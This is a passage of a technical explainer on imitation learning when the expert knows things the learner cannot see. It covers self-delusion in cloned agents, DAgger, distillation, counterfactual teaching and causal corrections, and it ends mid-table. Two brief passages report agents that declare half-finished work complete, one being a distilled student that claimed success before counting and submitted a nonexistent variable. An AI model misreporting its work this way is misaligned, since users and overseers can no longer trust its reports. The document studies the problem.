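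Models do better in other tests. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites experiments in which a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions recognised its own text in a range of tasks, while the base model did poorly. This suggests the ability may come from later training rather than from prediction alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reviews conflicting results. In one set of tests, models that seemed to recognise their own answers had picked whichever answer they considered best.

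A model can also respond differently to its own text without identifying it when asked. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Models were more certain of what came next after their own text than after text by other models, even when every model wrote as a pirate or a scientist. This could just be because a model's own style is easier for it to predict. The result also doesn't show that the models discounted their own text as evidence.

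*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a more relevant mechanism. When researchers put words into a model's reply, the model can sometimes detect that it hadn't intended them by comparing them with its earlier internal activity. This could protect a model against planted text. In the handbook task, though, the model does intend to open the file, and it needs to keep track of having chosen that file by guessing.

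Without special training, language models have little knowledge of how they make their choices. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) asked models to predict properties of the answers they would give, such as the second letter. Before training on such questions, GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised this to 49.4%. The trained models also predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same facts about them, but they failed on more complex tasks.

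*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour in nine evaluations. The correlation was 0.04, or 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. When the same models were asked about capable AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.28. More advanced models showed no clear improvement in knowledge specific to themselves.

### What deployed agents show

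Current agents can complete much longer tasks than these experiments might suggest. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, reports that the length of tasks leading models can complete has grown roughly exponentially across recent generations. But agents working for hours still lose track of earlier decisions, declare half-finished work complete and drift away from their goals.

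This success doesn't show what prediction alone can achieve, because deployed agents combine a predictor with other things, including later training and reasoning. In AppWorld, later training nearly doubled the success rate of a model that already followed instructions. When Sinha and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to add several numbers in one turn without reasoning, it could manage only a handful. DeepSeek-R1, a version of the same model that reasons first, could add more than 100 numbers.

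Agents also depend on a harness, the software that runs the loop, carries out tool calls, stores memories and retries failed steps. Chen, Wang and Qu report that the same model can complete longer tasks with a better harness. Serval's reminder of the correct count, a small example of what a harness can supply, corrected the model's behaviour without changing the model.

For the same reason, the failures of deployed agents don't establish the limits of prediction. An agent may drift from its goal because it wrongly treats its own actions as evidence, but a poor memory system or too much irrelevant text in its context could also cause the drift.

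A more direct comparison would test a purely pretrained model and its later versions in the same harness, on tasks where the people who wrote the training records knew something the model can't see. The Chinchilla experiment used a model trained only on prediction, but the prompt demonstrated how to experiment, so it doesn't show whether the model would have looked for missing information without that demonstration.

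## Why training on a model's own actions helps

Most of the later training that improved the agents described above, including the AppWorld agent, used the model's own attempts. This could help because a cloned policy's small errors compound once it acts, because the model cannot reproduce its expert's behaviour, or because the expert knew something the model doesn't. A longer log may be enough if small errors are the problem, and a larger model may be enough if the current one is too limited, but neither would make up for information that only the expert had.

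### Small errors over many steps

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) sets out the classic argument that mistakes compound. A policy cloned from an expert chooses the wrong action with some small probability ε in the situations the expert visited. After one mistake, it may reach a situation missing from its training data and keep making mistakes until the task ends. Its expected number of mistakes over H steps can be of order H²ε, compared with Hε for a predictor that only watches the expert.

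For instance, with an error rate of one in a thousand steps, a policy that never recovers from its first mistake spends an average of 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step task, compared with 0.1 for a policy that recovers at once. In a 200-step task, the figures are 18.8 and 0.2.

The remedy that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell propose, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's records.
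2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

The extra loss compared with the expert is then roughly u × H × ε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the policies themselves reach, and u is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. When a car drifts towards the edge of its lane, u is small, so the extra loss grows only in proportion to H. But u can be as large as H if the car drives off a bridge, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for cloning.

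Foster, Block and Misra argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that this comparison is unfair to cloning. The H² bound starts from the error rate per step, whereas they start from the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the two follow the same path until their first disagreement. This probability is therefore the same even when the learner is in control and faces situations created by its own actions.

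They prove that cloning with the log loss, the −log π(a | s) that language models also use, very probably falls short of such an expert by at most

8 × R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where R is the range of possible total rewards, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, n is the number of records and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The number of steps doesn't appear. With a million possible policies, 10,000 records and δ at 1%, the shortfall is at most 1.5% of R, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R itself grows with H, but only in proportion. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method, interactive or not, can improve on this growth for every class of policies.

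The result requires a realizable expert, meaning one that the learner can match exactly. It is also more favourable for policies that use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. DAgger can still be better for policies with separate parameters for each step. Learning from an expert who acts partly at random takes more records, but interacting with the expert doesn't in general reduce the number.

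In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy's shortfall didn't grow with episode length. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture.

### A student that cannot match its teacher

In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested language models with a realizable expert. Their interactive method was on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and a teacher model calculates the probability of each word. Training then makes the student more likely to write text to which the teacher assigns a high probability. As in DAgger, the teacher's feedback covers situations that the student has reached.

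To create an expert that the student could certainly match, researchers improved a small model with reinforcement learning, then trained the original model to imitate the improved one. The tasks were Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers into a target (8 × 3 × (2 − 1) = 24), and two sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's responses matched the expert's accuracy on all three, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster.

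With two other kinds of expert, however, the student fell well short of its expert. For Countdown, the researchers fine-tuned the student on correct solutions alone, and for school mathematics, on responses from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that solves over 95% of the problems.

That comparison didn't include on-policy distillation from the same experts, so the case for interaction here rests on earlier studies and a proof. The proof concerns single-step tasks, where errors can't compound. For example, a teacher might solve 99% of problems with a leap the student can't follow and the other 1% in small steps the student could learn. Only about 1% of the teacher's records then help the student, and it needs more records as this share shrinks. If the student writes out small steps of its own, the teacher can score them immediately.

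A teacher's scores also have to favour correct responses. Zhang and colleagues distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same small model, which initially averaged 25.0% on competition problems. One teacher raised the average to 32.8%, the other only to 27.1%. But a student can do well without closely resembling its teacher. Zhang and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. Their distributions of response length differed by 30%, on a scale where 100% means no overlap, but their accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points.

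A more capable student could close this kind of gap by working out the solution itself, because the solution to a Countdown puzzle depends only on the numbers in the prompt.

### What no student could match

In the handbook task, nothing in the prompt determines which of the ten files is current. More generally, *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) states that if two situations look the same to the student but the teacher can tell them apart and acts differently in each, the student can't match the teacher because it has to respond to both in the same way. Hidden information therefore makes the expert unrealizable, whatever the student can compute, so the guarantee for log-loss cloning no longer applies.

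*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. With one common loss, the best possible student matches the teacher's behavior averaged over everything the extra information might have been, and updating the student can't remove the loss that remains. After a 1.7-billion-parameter model had gone wrong on a problem, it recovered in 37% of cases, while a copy that saw the solution recovered in 77%.

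### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues designed counterfactual teaching for experts with hidden information. It proceeds as follows:

1. The training program draws a hidden fact, such as which arm of a bandit is best, and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model predicts what the expert would do next, given the history so far.
3. The model samples an action of its own from this prediction, and the program carries it out.
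4. The expert reveals what they would have done at that point. The model's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action.
5. The environment replies to the model's action. The model has also predicted this reply, and it incurs the usual loss for a wrong prediction.
6. The model's action and the reply go into the history, and the process repeats from step 2.

The expert's answers affect the loss but never enter the history. Every action in the history therefore came from a model without access to the hidden fact, so training doesn't reward the model for treating those actions as evidence about that fact.

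In the five-armed bandit described earlier, a model trained this way learns to pull arm 3 again after a failure with probability 0.14, not 0.27. The history looks the same as it would in a log of the expert's pulls, but a model that didn't know which arm was best made the first pull, so its choice of arm 3 isn't evidence that arm 3 is best.

DAgger collects the same kind of answers, but to correct distribution shift, so it becomes less useful as the student gets better at predicting the expert. Ortega and colleagues point out that when the expert has information the student lacks, the expert's answers remain necessary even when the student predicts the expert well.

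On-policy distillation can also work like counterfactual teaching if the teacher knows the hidden fact. A teacher that sees only the same text as the student might make the same mistake. For example, if a student has guessed that Maxwell wrote a paper, a larger model that doesn't know the author could also treat the guess as informed and give high scores to further claims about Maxwell.

For the handbook task, counterfactual teaching would require someone who had been at the meeting to watch thousands of attempts and say each time which file to open.

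### Learning from the replies

Predicting the environment's replies, the fifth step of counterfactual teaching, needs no expert. *True Agents Model the World* (2026) reports experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect with ECHO, a method that combines reinforcement learning with a loss for predicting the replies of the model's tools. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, described earlier, models were first trained to predict replies in recorded sessions. With ECHO, the model produces the sessions itself, so it learns to predict replies to its own actions.

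In the main experiment, models wrote programs in Forth, a language that was probably rare in their training data. They could submit code, run it and search the documentation. GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, did better on new Forth problems when training also put a very small weight on the replies than with reinforcement learning alone. The advantage lasted for about 500 training steps, after which the model's results suddenly dropped. By then it had trained on its 419 problems almost ten times, so it may have memorised them. With a weight ten times as large, its results began to collapse after about 50 steps.

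The effect on documentation searches was inconsistent. GLM-4.5-Air searched more at its peak than the same model trained on reward alone, and its searching declined more slowly. In longer runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, searches rose briefly and then almost stopped, while the version trained on reward alone went on to search far more. Prime Intellect hypothesizes that a model that predicts replies well benefits most from the documentation at first and no longer needs it after learning its contents.

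In short early tests, the small model got worse at its tasks when trained only on the replies, with no reward. A model can learn what each action leads to without learning which action to take.

### The padlock

Douglas and colleagues tested whether retraining on a model's own games removes self-delusion. In their game, a padlock opens when its 15 switches match a secret code. The code for ten of the switches is the same in every game, and the code for the other five changes at random. The experts in the log know the whole code, so they flip each wrong switch once and always succeed. The log contains the starting positions, the flips and the result, but not the code.

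A small transformer trained on this log can learn the ten fixed switches. It can also learn that the padlock is open once an expert has finished with the last five, and it will predict that the padlock is open after its own guesses too. Douglas and colleagues let the model play, labelled its unsuccessful games as failures, and trained it further on those games.

They measured delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probability that the padlock had opened and the true probability. A model that was certain the padlock had opened when the true probability was one in four would score ln 4, or about 1.386.

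| Training | Delusion | Padlocks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | – | 0.05% |

Retraining corrected most of the error in the model's forecast without an expert's help. It hardly changed how often the model opened the padlock, because a more accurate forecast doesn't give the model the code. The percentages correspond to 1,667 and 1,746 successes in 10,240 games, a difference that could be due to chance.

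A single guess at the five switches is right one time in 32. The model probably did better than this because it flipped one switch at a time. If it flipped each switch once, it would pass through six of the 32 settings and succeed in 19% of games, which is close to both results. A player allowed 31 flips could try all 32 settings and always open the padlock. The experts never had to search like this, and the model's own games presumably contained little systematic searching either.

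The expert games were still valuable, because the model that learned from them opened the padlock over 300 times as often as the one trained only on random games. Douglas and colleagues therefore recommend learning a task's structure from a log and then removing the delusion with a smaller amount of interaction.

### An action the informed expert never takes

Correcting self-delusion leaves some problems unsolved, as a small change to the prize-or-frog problem shows. One of the two boxes still contains a prize worth 1, the other contains a frog worth 0, and only the expert knows which is which. But the player now has a third action, "look", which reveals where the prize is and reduces the reward by 0.1.

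The expert never looks, because they would take a penalty to learn something they already know. In counterfactual teaching, the expert therefore never answers "look" for the first move, but answers "box 1" and "box 2" half the time each, so training pushes the model's probability of looking towards zero.

An untrained model will sometimes look by accident. The expert would then open the box where the model has just seen the prize, so the model can learn how to use what it sees. It will still stop looking, because the loss on its first move depends only on what the expert would do.

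| Agent | First move | Belief after opening a box unseen | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed expert | Opens the right box | – | 1 |
| Ordinary clone | Opens a box at random | Certain of the prize | 0.5 |
| Corrected imitator | Opens a box at random | Even chance of the prize | 0.5 |
| Agent that looks | Looks | – | 0.9 |

Looking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is below 0.5. A larger model, more records from the same expert or more rounds of counterfactual teaching would not make the imitator look.

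Reinforcement learning can teach the model to look before it opens a box. Attempts that begin with a look earn a reward of 0.9 if the model then opens the right box, and attempts without a look earn 0.5 on average, so training will make looking more common. But the model has to look occasionally for this to start, and imitating an informed expert makes looking rare.

A model can also learn to look from demonstrators who don't know where the prize is. They look first and then open the box with the prize, and both choices depend only on what the record shows, so plain behaviour cloning on their records would earn 0.9. If half the demonstrators knew where the prize was and half didn't, a clone would look half the time and earn 0.7 on average.

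*Tiger* is a well-known problem with the same structure and higher stakes. In the version in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021), one door hides a tiger, worth −100, and another a treasure, worth 10. The agent hears a roar that comes from the tiger's door 85% of the time, and it can listen again for a reward of −1. An expert who knows where the tiger is never listens. A corrected imitator would open a door after the first roar, choosing the one more likely to hide the treasure only 85% of the time, and would lose 18 on average. After two roars from the same door, opening the other one gains 6.7 on average, before subtracting the penalty for listening.

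Informed teachers can still teach some kinds of exploration. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) uses a task with three doors, where the target stays the same over several episodes. The teacher knows the target, and the student has to infer it from its earlier attempts. As in a bandit problem, trying a door also tests it, so the student doesn't need a separate action to gather information. A student that picks at random among the doors it hasn't ruled out will find the target by its third attempt.

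### Changing the teacher

Mammadov and colleagues created a task in which simulated agents need a separate action to gather information. In TunnelVision, an agent has to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. The teacher sees all the cells around it, while the student sees only the three cells in front and has to turn to see the others. The teacher can reach the goal without turning, so it doesn't demonstrate the action the student needs to see the other cells. In a second task, Corners, the target is in one of four corners. Only the teacher knows which one, so the student has to search.

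The table shows how often the student reached the goal. The teachers succeeded in at least 93% of attempts with every method.

| Method | TunnelVision | Corners |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 12% | 24% |
| DAgger | 15% | 38% |
| Reward plus a bonus for agreeing with the teacher | 0% | 28% |
| Teacher penalised for being hard to imitate | 74% | 37% |
| Reward alone, no teacher | 100% | 100% |
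| RAIL | 100% | 100% |

DAgger barely helped in TunnelVision, because the teacher's action labels never included turning to look. Combining imitation with reward did even worse, though training on reward alone solved the task. When the students received the same observations as the teacher, all the imitation methods matched or nearly matched the teacher, which is good evidence that the missing information caused the failures.

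RAIL restricts the teacher to information that the student also has. It does this by training two networks, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's, to produce nearly the same output at any given moment. The teacher then learns by reinforcement learning from this shared output alone, so it has to turn in order to see. After training, the student uses the teacher's policy with its own observations.

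A check in Corners suggested that the teacher's output no longer contained the hidden information. Small networks could identify the target corner from that output only 25.4% of the time, about chance, but they could always identify the agent's position. The researchers also had to prevent the reward from changing the two observation networks. Without this, information that only the teacher had returned, and the student's success rate in TunnelVision fell to 18%.

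In these two tasks, RAIL did no better than reinforcement learning without a teacher. It did better when the student had to act from images, reaching 98% instead of 78% in a three-dimensional navigation task. RAIL requires paired teacher and student observations from the same moments, which are easy to obtain in a simulator. Mammadov and colleagues do not guarantee that the student can reproduce the resulting policy.

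*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) keeps the teacher unchanged and varies how much the student imitates it. A second network predicts the teacher's action from the student's observations. The student imitates the teacher where these predictions are accurate and learns mainly from reward where they are not.

### Search agents with informed teachers

Language-model developers now use informed teachers too, especially in self-distillation. In *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how such a teacher judges a student's searches. Of 698 searches that a 3-billion-parameter model made while answering questions, they counted 396 as useful because hiding the relevant passages in the results made the model's final answer worse. Telling the teacher the fact that a search was meant to find lowered its score for 251 of these useful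 searches (63%), so the student often got less credit for looking up something the teacher already knew.

To correct this, Sun and colleagues first estimate how reliably the student could state the fact without searching. They also score each action with two versions of the teacher, one given the fact and one instructed to look for it. The less likely the student is to know the fact, the more weight the second version gets. These scores only adjust the reward for a correct final answer and can't reverse it.

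The resulting 7-billion-parameter model answered an average of 48.0% of questions correctly over seven benchmarks, compared with 47.6% for the best alternative. The gain is small, but the model also shifted its searches toward questions that were more likely to need them. Compared with a similar method without the correction, it searched 2.9% more on questions that require several facts and 7.2% less on questions that require one.

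Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, found more serious effects in AppWorld and in a set of software engineering tasks. In one example, a teacher with instructions for the task fetched a user's music recommendations, counted the artists and submitted the most frequent one. The student had been trained to match such teachers but had no instructions itself. It opened the playlists instead, declared the task complete before counting anything, and submitted a variable that didn't exist. It had learned the teacher's brief, confident style without the information the teacher relied on. In the worst case, the model performed worse after self-distillation than before training. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) describes a related effect in mathematics, where self-distillation can suppress a model's expressions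 of uncertainty.

Su and colleagues instead provide the extra information as a short hint when a model fails most of its attempts at a task. Another model writes the hint, and the first model tries again with it in the prompt. Training then rewards the successful attempts, with the hint still in the prompt, so the model never has to imitate actions whose reasons it can't see. In tests without hints, the average score was 7% to 58% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

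Almost all of the improvement came from steps that the hint had not determined, such as correcting a date format. On tasks the original model couldn't solve, 78% of the successful attempts with hints had a single step that accounted for most of the hint's measurable influence, or that was the only step with a large share of it. What the model learned at these steps carried over least to attempts without a hint. If the decisive step is to search, a hint may therefore help the model learn everything except to decide to search.

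## Whether a log can be corrected without new interaction

Developers can't always collect new interaction. A hospital can't let a half-trained policy treat patients, and the employees who edited the handbook may have left the company.

Ortega and colleagues point out that even a very large log can't show what would have happened if the model had acted differently from the expert while the hidden variable stayed the same. Any correction therefore requires an assumption about that variable. Researchers have since proposed several such assumptions, some much easier to check than others.

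### Drawing the causes

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) examines when a learner can match an expert who saw more than it does. In the paper's example, a model learns how drivers accelerate from drone footage of a highway. The footage shows each car's position and speed, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the drivers also reacted to. The paper assumes that the developer can draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, including the hidden causes, but doesn't know how strong any effect is.

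Their test has two steps:

1. Delete every arrow that leaves the action.
2. Look for a set of inputs, all visible to the learner, that blocks every remaining connection between the action and the outcome.

If such a set exists, a policy that clones the expert's action from those inputs will perform as well as the expert. In the highway example, no such set exists, because one connection runs through the light:

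acceleration ← tail light → outcome

Now suppose the light is faulty and comes on at random. Drivers still react to it, but it is now unrelated to the traffic, so the arrow from the light to the outcome disappears. The diagram then passes the test. The clone has no data on when the drivers saw the light, but it can accelerate as often as they did at each position and speed, and the results will be the same on average.

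Zhang and colleagues also give a numerical version of the failing case. The right action depends on both the recorded positions and the light, and the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the positions are. The drivers always act correctly and earn a reward of 1, while the clone earns 0.5 even though it reproduces their actions at exactly the same frequencies.

A failed test means that in at least one world consistent with the diagram, no policy learned from the log can match the expert. Imitation may still be possible in the actual world, and Zhang and colleagues show that the data in a log sometimes allow it when the diagram alone does not. The data do not help in the handbook task, because nothing in the model's input shows which version is current.

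*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to several actions in a row. One of its examples amounts to a game with two hidden coins. The expert sees the first coin and copies it with the first action. A screen then shows whether the coins differ, and the expert copies the screen with the second action. The reward is 1 if the two actions differ when the second coin shows heads or match when it shows tails, so the expert always wins.

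Suppose an imitator can't see the first coin and has to guess its first action. It can copy the screen perfectly afterwards, but it wins only half the time. An older test for sequences of actions passes this case because it treats the later actions as fixed in advance. Kumor and colleagues instead work backwards from the last action, checking each action on the assumption that the imitator will also choose all the later ones.

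Any such correction depends on the causal diagram being right. A log can sometimes show that a diagram is wrong, because each diagram implies that certain variables should be unrelated once others are known. Passing this test doesn't confirm the diagram, since a hidden cause may leave no trace in the recorded variables. If a developer forgot about the tail light, the diagram would still pass and the clone would predict held-out footage as well as the footage allows, so the mistake would appear only when the clone drove.

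### Mazes with wind and tremors

A diagram can also show that the learner should ignore an input. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* tests this with simulated robots in mazes. In one task, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in changing wind. The expert knows which way its body is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind deflects. In a second task, a humanoid robot walks during earth tremors. The imitator can't observe the speed of its centre of mass and has a vibration sensor that the tremors disturb.

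The compass reading depends on both the robot's orientation and the wind. These are unrelated in general, but they become related once the reading is known. If the needle points east and no wind is pushing it there, the robot must be facing east. A policy that uses the compass therefore links the expert's action, which depends on orientation, to the wind, which affects the outcome. This is why the test described above excludes the compass.

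The table shows how often each policy reached the goal after the wind or tremor pattern changed from the one in the demonstrations.

| Maze | Expert | Cloning with the sensor | Cloning without it | Best interactive method without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| Four-legged, large | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
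| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Only the two cloning columns show results from learning purely from a log. The interactive methods in the last column also took up to 2 million steps in the environment, though without seeing any rewards. Cloning without the sensor worked well in the shorter maze but drifted off course in longer ones, the ordinary problem of compounding errors. The differences in the last row could be due to chance.

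During training, while the wind still followed its original pattern, the interactive methods did about equally well with and without the compass. A simplified example in the same paper shows how the fault can stay hidden. A traveller chooses between a sheltered route, which succeeds 75% of the time, and an exposed one, which succeeds only in calm weather. The expert can't see the wind and takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two-thirds of the time. The imitator's compass correctly shows the direction the expert is facing in calm weather, but wind reverses the reading.

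When the wind blows on a quarter of days, the expert succeeds 75% of the time and an imitator that follows the compass succeeds 69% of the time. When it blows on three-quarters of days, the expert's success rate falls to 58% and the imitator's falls to 40%, because the imitator now takes the exposed route mostly when the wind is blowing. A policy that ignores the compass and copies the expert's overall mix of routes matches the expert's success rate in both cases.

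Discarding an input also removes any useful information it carries. When the researchers reduced the distortion of the compass to 15% of its full strength, one interactive method solved the medium maze 80.5% of the time with the compass and 76.6% without it. Plain cloning still did worse with the compass, solving the maze 47.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% without it.

The method assumes that the diagram is correct and that the influence of each disturbance fades within a set number of steps. The second assumption lets developers analyse a short window in seconds instead of a whole 2,000-step episode in about four hours. If a developer omits an arrow from the diagram, or a disturbance's influence lasts longer than the window, the method may keep an input it should drop. The researchers could check both assumptions because they had built the simulator.

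### Learning from long records

Suppose each record from the five-armed bandit contains 1,000 pulls on one machine. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time, so the record also contains about 100 pulls of each of the other four arms. The record then shows what arm 3 pays even on a machine where arm 1 is best.

Vuorio and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, records like these are enough to learn the corrected policy, which treats the agent's own actions as interventions. The procedure is as follows:

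1. In each record i, count how often each reply followed each action in each situation. This gives an estimate Pᵢ of how that environment responds. Count the expert's actions in the same way to get an estimate πᵢ of the expert's policy.
2. During deployment, give each record a weight proportional to the product of Pᵢ(reply | situation, action) over all the replies the agent has received.
3. Choose the next action from the weighted average of the policies πᵢ.

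The weights depend on the replies to the agent's actions but not on how likely an expert was to take those actions. After one failed pull of arm 3, each record from a machine where arm 3 is best has a weight of 0.25, and every other record has a weight of 0.75. The agent therefore correctly gives arm 3 a 0.08 probability of being the best.

The proof requires infinitely many records, each infinitely long. The hidden variable must stay the same throughout each record, and every action must keep recurring in every situation. A developer can check the last condition by counting, and most logs will fail it. An expert who always pulls the right arm leaves no evidence about the others, so a more skilful expert can make the log less useful. Each handbook record contains only one opened file.

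Checking that the hidden variable stays fixed is harder. Comparing early and late replies in each record would reveal some changes. If a road is icy only in places, an agent that assumes a constant surface will apply its conclusions about one stretch to the next.

### Inferring the hidden variable

Real records are finite, so Vuorio and colleagues also developed a practical method with three neural networks. The first converts a history into a code that represents the hidden variable. The second predicts the environment's next response from the code, the situation and the action. The third chooses an action from the code and the situation.

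The first two networks train together on episodes in which the agent itself acts. Because the agent doesn't know the hidden variable, its actions carry no information about that variable, and the first network has to infer the code from the replies. That network then assigns codes to the expert's records, and the third network learns by behaviour cloning to act as the expert did for each code. This method requires the agent to interact with the environment, but the expert doesn't have to answer any questions.

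On the bandit, this method closely matched the exact corrected policy. In three simulated control tasks, it clearly outperformed plain cloning. It matched DAgger, which can ask the expert for help, in two of the tasks and came close in the third. One task gave a running robot a signal that showed whether it was too fast or too slow. When the signal was always right, plain cloning already did as well as DAgger, so the researchers randomised the signal 20% of the time to create a problem that needed correcting.

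Vuorio and colleagues also describe a version that uses only the log. It trains a model of the environment on the experts' records, runs a policy inside that model, and uses the resulting artificial episodes to train the network that infers the code. They tested only the version with real interaction. The offline version is only as good as its model of the environment, whose predictions are guesses for any action the experts never took.

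Both versions assume that the environment's replies reveal whatever the expert knew. In the handbook task, the reply "File saved" reveals none of that knowledge, so the method could at best stop the agent from becoming falsely confident.

### Instrumental variables

Economists have long used another method to separate causes from correlations. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of an airline that wants to know how ticket prices affect sales. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so in a log that doesn't record holidays, higher prices may appear to increase sales. Fuel costs can help isolate the effect of price, because they change the ticket price without changing how many people want to fly.

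In this invented log, half the weeks are holidays and fuel is expensive half the time.

| Week | Fuel | Ticket price | Tickets sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cheap | $100 | 200 |
| Ordinary | Expensive | $120 | 180 |
| Holiday | Cheap | $150 | 250 |
| Holiday | Expensive | $170 | 230 |

A straight line fitted to these prices and sales suggests that each extra dollar sells 0.72 more tickets. If we instead group the weeks by fuel cost, the average price is $20 higher and average sales are 20 tickets lower when fuel is expensive, so each extra dollar reduces sales by one ticket. This is the true effect in every week, and the calculation did not use the holiday column.

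Fuel cost is an instrumental variable here, so it must be related to the price, unrelated to the hidden confounder, and able to affect sales only through the price. The log is enough to confirm the first condition but generally not the other two. If expensive fuel also led ten people a week to fly instead of drive, the same calculation would show a loss of only half a ticket per dollar, and the airline would set its prices too high.

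The method applies to imitation with the situation in place of the price and the expert's action in place of sales. If a distracted driver steers left for three seconds, the log shows a car left of the lane's centre and a driver still steering left. A clone could learn from this to steer left whenever the car is too far left. The car's position before the distraction began can serve as an instrument, because it affects the current position but is unrelated to the distraction.

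An earlier method always used the immediately preceding situation, which works only if each disturbance affects no more than two consecutive actions. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, show that its performance drops considerably when disturbances affect three. Their own method searches for a valid instrument in the log. For each earlier situation, it looks for a function l such that the remainder

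action − l(current situation)

averages zero whatever the earlier situation was. It then tests whether this remainder is completely independent of the earlier situation. If not, it tries a situation further back.

With unlimited data, a valid instrument always passes this test. An invalid one fails if the system is linear and at least some of the relevant noise is not normally distributed, or if a nonlinear system meets a more technical condition. In a linear system where all the noise is normal, every candidate passes, because the first step has already removed the correlation and uncorrelated variables in such a system are also independent. The method would then accept the most recent situation as an instrument even if the driver was already distracted. A pass is therefore weak evidence of validity if the recorded data look linear and normally distributed.

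Once Zeng and colleagues have an instrument, they can learn the policy either with a simulator or from the log alone. Their method did better than the earlier one in three simulated control tasks.

These corrections remove disturbances that the imitator shouldn't copy, such as distraction, but they don't supply useful knowledge that the expert had. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* handles both kinds of hidden variable. Its policy uses the history to infer what the expert knew, while an instrument removes the effect of the disturbances. This requires the history to contain some sign of what the expert knew. The thesis proves how quickly the learned policy improves with more data and reports better results than earlier methods.

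### Recording what the expert knew

Changing what goes into future logs can be simpler than correcting old ones. A log can omit the expert's exact observation if it contains enough to reconstruct it. Kumor and colleagues give the example of a driver who reacts to car horns. A car that learns from video can't hear the horns, but in this example the positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side completely determine whether a horn sounds. A learner with cameras on all sides can therefore work out what the driver heard and match the driver's reward of 1. Without the side camera, every policy earns 0.5.

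The deployed agent must also have the information added to the log. If a company adds the minutes of the meeting to its old handbook records but doesn't give them to the agent, the agent still won't know which file to open. The minutes would still be useful in training, because developers can use them to estimate how the expert acts and how the environment replies for each value of the hidden fact. They can then have the agent infer that fact without treating its own choices as evidence. This would prevent self-delusion, but the agent still wouldn't search for the fact.

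The order of events matters too. The prize-or-frog records could come from a game in which an assistant puts the prize in whichever box the expert opens. A record of the prize's position would rule out that game only if it was made before the expert chose.

Recorded searches are more reliable than written reasons, because a clone can learn to invent reasons. Suppose every employee first opens the minutes, reads that version 4 is current, and then opens version 4. A clone can copy both steps correctly, because employees open the minutes whichever version is current, and the clone can then read the version number from the file system.

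This assumes that the search itself doesn't contain the answer. Someone who adds searches to old records and already knows the answer might write the query "Is version 4 current?" A clone would learn to put a random number in that query and might then treat the number as evidence. Developers could check for this by training a small model to predict the current version from the queries alone. If the model is right more than one time in ten, the queries reveal the answer. A similar problem may have contributed to the poor AppWorld results, where the recorded sessions came from programs written by people who already knew what the apps contained.

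### Marking the model's own words

Another proposal is to mark which words the model wrote, so that it doesn't treat them as an expert's. Ortega and colleagues argue that an observed word and the same word as an intervention are best treated as two different symbols. With a vocabulary of two words, marking raises the number of possible three-word histories from 2³ = 8 to 4³ = 64, and the model has to learn what follows each. In a conversation, nobody knows in advance who will write which word, so training has to cover every word in both forms.

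Marking each action as the expert's or the model's doesn't by itself train the model to treat them differently. If the log contains only expert actions, the mark for the model's actions never appears in training, so the network's response to it is arbitrary. Adding that mark to some of the expert's actions doesn't help, as the prize-or-frog problem shows.

| Who chose the box | Mark in the record | Records | Prizes found |
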